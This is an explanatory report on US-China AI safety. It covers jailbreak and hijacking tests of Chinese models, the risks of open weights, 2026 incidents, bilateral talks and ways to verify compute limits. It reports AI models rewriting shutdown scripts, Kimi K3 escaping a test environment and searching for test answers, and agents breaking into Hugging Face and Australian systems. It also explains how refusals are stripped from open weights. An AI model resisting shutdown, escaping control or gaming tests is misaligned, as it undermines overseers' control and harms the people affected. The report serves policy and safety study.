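Direct tests are better evidence than published policies. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models were much easier than American ones to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and to hijack with hostile instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords, according to NIST. One of the four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, has open weights, so open weights alone may not explain the difference.

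CAISI has a political interest in such findings, but a later test paid for by DeepSeek also found weak resistance to jailbreaks. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a version of V4 Pro from August. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings. The new version was much safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. Yet its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences. Because an American government tester and a Chinese organisation paid by DeepSeek found the same weakness, the result is hard to attribute to bias.

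Concordia AI also tested whether the model would resist being switched off. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12% with them. It often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so these rates may differ in ordinary use.

Chinese labs can make a model avoid a subject when the law requires it. In a test of political censorship, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The model was most restrictive in Chinese, the language of the market where Moonshot must satisfy regulators. This suggests that weak protection against hacking is due more to the labs' priorities than to a lack of skill, although jailbreaks are harder to block than ordinary political questions.

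Kimi K3 is the clearest case. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. They published this four days before Moonshot released the weights, so nobody could yet have removed the safeguards. K3's weaker hacking skills limited the damage it could do. The result doesn't compare K3's safeguards with those of American models, because the testers had switched the American ones off. It does show that Moonshot offered a model that would help anyone who asked it to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

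### Moonshot removes the hacking data

Three months later, Moonshot removed hacking material from the text and task environments used to train K3.1 Pro, instead of teaching the model to refuse. This makes sense for a model that anyone can modify, because removing a refusal is easier than adding missing knowledge.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were as follows:

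| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not remove.

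Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", Baptista reports. According to Constantin, K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, so by that measure it did not extend the frontier even among open models. AISI, however, calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. Moonshot can say it kept its word because the best closed models are still better at hacking, but a lab that trails those models could keep the same promise without removing anything.

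Moonshot's safeguards against hacking are much weaker than those of the leading American labs. Its K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin. An American who wants similar help from Mythos has to apply to Anthropic and accept monitoring.

Still, decisions by two Chinese labs count against the idea that such labs release whatever they can build. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety and reported the loss. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

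### American failures in 2026

American companies were responsible for some of the worst incidents of the year. In January, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made an estimated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and the EU began investigating X, the platform that carries it. Chinese law addresses this kind of harm more directly than American federal law. OpenAI and Google also face lawsuits from families who say chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by relatives who then killed themselves.

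Agents have escaped their developers' control in both countries. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment, and Constantin writes that it searched online for the answers to the test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the most serious known case, agents from the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

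The public record contains more American failures than Chinese ones, but this is poor evidence that American companies are less safe. They have more powerful models, run more agents and disclose more, and California now requires them to report critical incidents. A Chinese company that had a similar accident inside its own network could probably keep it secret for longer.

The American government has also pushed against safety limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it normally applies to foreign adversaries. A judge later put the president's order on hold. The dispute weakens the assumption that an American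 lead would give control of AI to a government that wants tight limits on it.

Despite its limits, Anthropic has faced controversy over military use. The Future of Life Institute cites a reported link between Anthropic's models and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that a human had made the final decision. Washington accuses leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

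### What changes when the weights are public

Developers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs separately, and watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, and they are the easiest to remove. One common method compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and deletes it from the weights.

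In Concordia AI's tests, guardrails raised DeepSeek's resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the kind of danger. A company that uses DeepSeek's protected service gets that benefit, but someone who runs the bare weights does not. An open model therefore has two safety ratings, one with guardrails and one without, and the lower one is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker.

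A developer also cannot recall an open model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company could switch it off. Neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot could do the same with Kimi K3, because copies are on computers around the world. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can fix the next model but not the copies people already have.

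For this reason, developers have to test what an attacker could modify open models to do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original after finding that even the dangerous version stayed below its threshold for high risk. A regulator in either country could require the same test, which would be more useful for open models than checking whether they refuse harmful requests.

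Openness has safety benefits too. Outsiders can examine the weights, repeat a developer's tests and study how the model works without asking permission. Companies can run the model privately on sensitive data. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in older software that gets little attention, and Hugging Face relied on one to defend itself. These benefits are strongest when the model is well behind the frontier, because defenders with access to better closed models have already had time to fix the flaws it can find.

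That head start exists only because the leading labs keep their weights private. If a Chinese lab took the lead and immediately published the weights of its best model, defenders would get no head start. Moonshot's stated aim suggests it would hold something back in that position, but it has never had a model strong enough to test this.

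## Whether Washington and Beijing can agree on limits and check them

Neither government can regulate the other's labs, so a limit that binds labs in both countries would require an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. They had not agreed to limit any model or settled how each could check that the other was keeping its commitments.

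### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Neither government had said it wanted to let a computer make that decision, so the promise required little of them, and it included no way to verify compliance.

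Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. During their Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. The first official AI talks under Trump followed in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump was less keen in public, posting on the morning of the Washington summit that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

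The governments published the results of that summit on September 25 and 26. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue and promised it "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but Beijing kept writing "AI". Trump uses the term for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superintelligence that worries Aschenbrenner and his critics. Separately, the two sides agreed to sign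 a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The presidents seem to have gone further in Shenzhen on November 19, but the details come only from the American side. Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI.

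Bessent announced a second result on November 20, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a drone could choose its own targets once a commander had approved the operation. The difference matters because the Pentagon had fought Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

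Chinese state media reported neither result. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. In Xinhua's Korean-language account, Trump also wanted closer cooperation on superintelligence. Both accounts are short summaries, so the omissions don't show that Bessent was wrong. But Washington will find it hard to hold China to the military understanding until Beijing confirms it in its own words.

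It is unclear whether the two governments held another round of the dialogue in November. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had announced no date. A week later, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month, in a caption to an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting since, so the New York talks are the only round both have confirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

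### What each side wants, and why it distrusts the other

Washington wants to keep its lead while reducing the danger from criminals, terrorists and accidents. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead. But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each government thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, each has a reason to wait for better terms.

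Xi's clearest request is for chips, but Washington may have less to offer than it once did. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own supply. Beijing also wants more countries to have a say. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists this as one of three directions for the talks.

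Both governments fear hackers using the other country's models. China's security minister named Claude and GPT as a danger in September, and Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Preventing such attacks is probably the two governments' strongest shared interest, though Bessent concluded that American labs must stay ahead.

The distrust has specific causes. Before the Beijing summit, Washington punished three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A White House memo also accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials can point out that Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. They also link AI to other disputes. In July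 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in the same meeting where he asked for cooperation on AI.

### Easy subjects

Warnings about incidents are the easiest subject to agree on, because a warning reveals little and doesn't slow either country's AI development. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

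According to EconoTimes, no public document explains who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what a government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. 玉渊谭天 calls for rules on what to report, how fast, and what should follow if a country fails to report.

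Such rules can be exact, as they were in earlier agreements. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. A comparable AI rule might require a warning within a day whenever a company's model enters computers in the other country without permission.

However, a government can pass on only what its companies have told it. An OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A hotline between capitals would not have sped up that warning. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. That refusal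 is a good reason for the regular contact that *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

Agreeing to keep third parties from misusing AI is nearly as easy in principle, since neither country wants terrorists to have help with a biological weapon. Agreeing on how to do it is harder, because the obvious American request is for China to restrict open-weight models, which are its most successful AI export.

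A further step would be to cooperate on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Abiri also wants the next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting by exchanging technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

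Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan in July 2026 that could serve as a template. As Clark summarises it, an American standards body would write tests for frontier models and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Labs would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and the law could later require them to do so. Hassabis hopes the plan will become a starting point for international standards. China could set up a similar body, and the two could run the same tests and compare results.

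The plan's weakness is its focus on release. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside organisation had it, so a 30-day review before release would have begun about 12 days after staff started using the model. A test at that point cannot prevent an accident during training.

### Limits, and how good the checks must be

Limits on capability or compute are much harder to agree on, because they restrict what the two countries are competing over and because a country could gain by cheating. Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council in September that governments work up to these limits. They would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the last of these steps, probably because alerts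 work without verification.

Verification means ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit. It doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, a country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability *p* of being found out early enough for its rival to start racing too. Its average score is then:

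4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

This is less than 3 whenever *p* is above one half, so a country with these scores should keep the agreement if the checks catch cheating more than half the time. The scores only rank the outcomes, so the exact figure means little, and a country that was keeping its word would want a higher chance of detection, because it gets 0 when its rival cheats and isn't caught. But the result shows that supporters of racing can accept a deal without trusting Beijing, as long as they believe the checks would work in time.

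Gan's model was built for labs, but it gives a rough idea of what two countries could gain from an agreement they could check. With the same values as before, but two countries in place of three labs, a racing country would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 4.25% (2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 0.5). If the countries could verify each other's restraint, they would follow the common rule and accept a month's delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%.

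### Counting chips and data centres

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips as they left the factory and track them to data centres. The largest data centres are visible in satellite images, which show their cooling equipment and power lines, and their electricity use shows whether they are running.

The count is least reliable for chips already sold. Beijing would have to declare smuggled chips, which would show Washington how they got past its controls. Even a small omission could matter. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s and left 3% of them off its list, those 30,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in about 100 days, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. They would need about 40 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, so satellite pictures would not reveal them.

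### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data center could check the chips' serial numbers and see whether they were connected by the very fast links that training a large model requires. They would learn less about what the chips were doing, because the same machines can switch within a day from training a model to answering customers' questions.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun short stretches of training to see whether the records matched the fingerprints.

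Random checks catch large violations efficiently. If 1% of a country's chips are being used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Companies would also worry that foreign inspectors might steal their weights or training methods, and American labs would be especially worried after years of accusations about distillation.

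### Mechanisms inside chips

Chipmakers could build some of the checks into the hardware. A trusted server can verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. This would catch a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Beijing, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing. A more ambitious mechanism would stop a chip from joining a large cluster without a licence.

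A determined government could take chips apart and try to extract the secret keys these mechanisms rely on. Trust is a more immediate problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Beijing would be reluctant to accept American monitoring inside its data centres, and Washington would have no reason to trust a mechanism that Huawei designed. The two countries might more readily accept devices that they built together and attached to the outside of the machines, but no arms treaty has relied on anything like them.

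### Shared tests and whistleblowers

Tests show what a model can do, which is what both governments ultimately care about. Testers need no permission to examine open-weight models, but they need the developer's cooperation for closed and unreleased ones, and a country that was cheating would not hand over its best model. A lab could also train a model to do badly on purpose, or improve it after the test. Results may mislead even when nobody cheats, since DeepSeek V4 Pro showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

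Sharing the tests themselves is also risky, because a good set of hacking tasks is good material for training a model to hack. The two countries would probably exchange results and keep the hardest tasks secret.

Whistleblowers can expose a secret project at an undeclared site, which every other method misses. Only one person among hundreds needs to speak. But this check works much better in the United States than in China. California protects employees who report dangers, while a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face espionage charges. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington, which would have to rely on its spies to make up the difference.

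### Why compute limits wear out

Suppose the two countries banned any training run above 10^26 operations in order to hold models at today's level. The limit would mean less every year, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters:

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
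|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

A cluster of 130 chips fits in one room. The governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. It is very uncertain how fast the compute needed will fall. If the compute needed only halved each year, a cheat would still need about 3,600 chips after three years, but the inspectors' job would get harder every year.

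A limit on a country's total number of chips would stay effective longer than a limit on individual training runs. Researchers need chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a country with fewer chips would find fewer ways around the limit.

Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, Kaplan's December paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, focuses on measuring what models can do rather than counting operations. The pretraining loss and internal ECI scores that Anthropic disclosed could be used to set a limit on how fast models improve. If labs had agreed to improve by no more than 14 ECI points a year, the recent rate for public models, Anthropic's unreleased models would have used up three-quarters of a year's allowance between August and November 2026.

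Training loss and benchmark scores both have drawbacks as treaty limits. Loss gives an early warning because developers see it during training, but labs can compare their losses only if they measure them on the same text in the same way, and OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly without a matching jump in its benchmark scores. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they come later and a lab can deliberately lower them. Most importantly, checking either measure would require each country to have access to the other's unreleased models, whereas each can estimate much of the other's compute from outside. An agreement would probably need chip counts to find where dangerous models could exist and tests to find out whether they do.

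### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear history offers some encouragement. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, neither allowed inspectors onto its territory, because each could count the other's silos by satellite. They agreed to on-site inspections in a 1987 treaty, after 15 years of practice with weaker checks. The largest data centres are also expensive and visible from space, and advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from very few places.

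The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for the models that the chips produce. Unlike a warhead, a model is a file that can be copied or made more powerful with a software update, and a thief can carry it out of the building. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so hiding 50 would have changed little, but one hidden training run could produce a model as good as any in the world. Private companies also build the models and earn most of their money from them, so governments would have to persuade shareholders to accept limits, which they did not have to do for missiles.

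The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is a less encouraging precedent. Laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. AI is easier to check than biology as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips, but it will become harder to check as that number falls.

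China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, arguing that the countries with far more should cut theirs first. While it is behind in AI, it could make the same argument about chips.

### Whether a narrower gap helps

A narrower gap makes a common ceiling on AI capabilities easier for the United States to accept. If both countries agreed to stop at the level of the best American model, American labs would have to wait for Chinese labs to catch up. That would take about three months now, compared with 14 months in May 2024. China would also be more willing to sign, because the agreement would not leave it permanently behind. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit missiles at about the time the Soviet Union caught up in numbers.

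But a narrow gap leaves less time to detect cheating. If China trained in secret for four months, it could take the lead before inspectors noticed. A country with a one-year lead could find out late and still respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies likewise keep to a slow pace only if each can see soon enough that the other has sped up. A narrow gap probably helps with warnings and shared tests, where both countries face the risks and neither gives up much, but it is unlikely to bring a limit on capability until verification takes weeks instead of months.

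The diplomatic record fits this but doesn't prove it. The Geneva talks, held when the American lead was longest, produced nothing lasting. The governments agreed on an incident channel in 2026, when the lead was much shorter. But they were already discussing guardrails in May, two months before Kimi K3, and the attack on Hugging Face gave both a new reason to talk, unrelated to who was ahead. After that summer, American and Chinese leaders would probably have wanted a channel whatever the size of the lead.

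More rounds of talks would help separate these explanations. If the gap matters more, Beijing should lose interest in limits after it falls behind, as it did in November, and Washington should become more interested after each strong Chinese release. If fear of accidents matters more, both should become more interested after serious incidents, whoever caused them. Neither pattern would mean much if the talks produced only statements about human control. A better sign of progress would be a government accepting a check that could embarrass it, such as declaring its largest data centres or letting the other country's testers examine a model before release.
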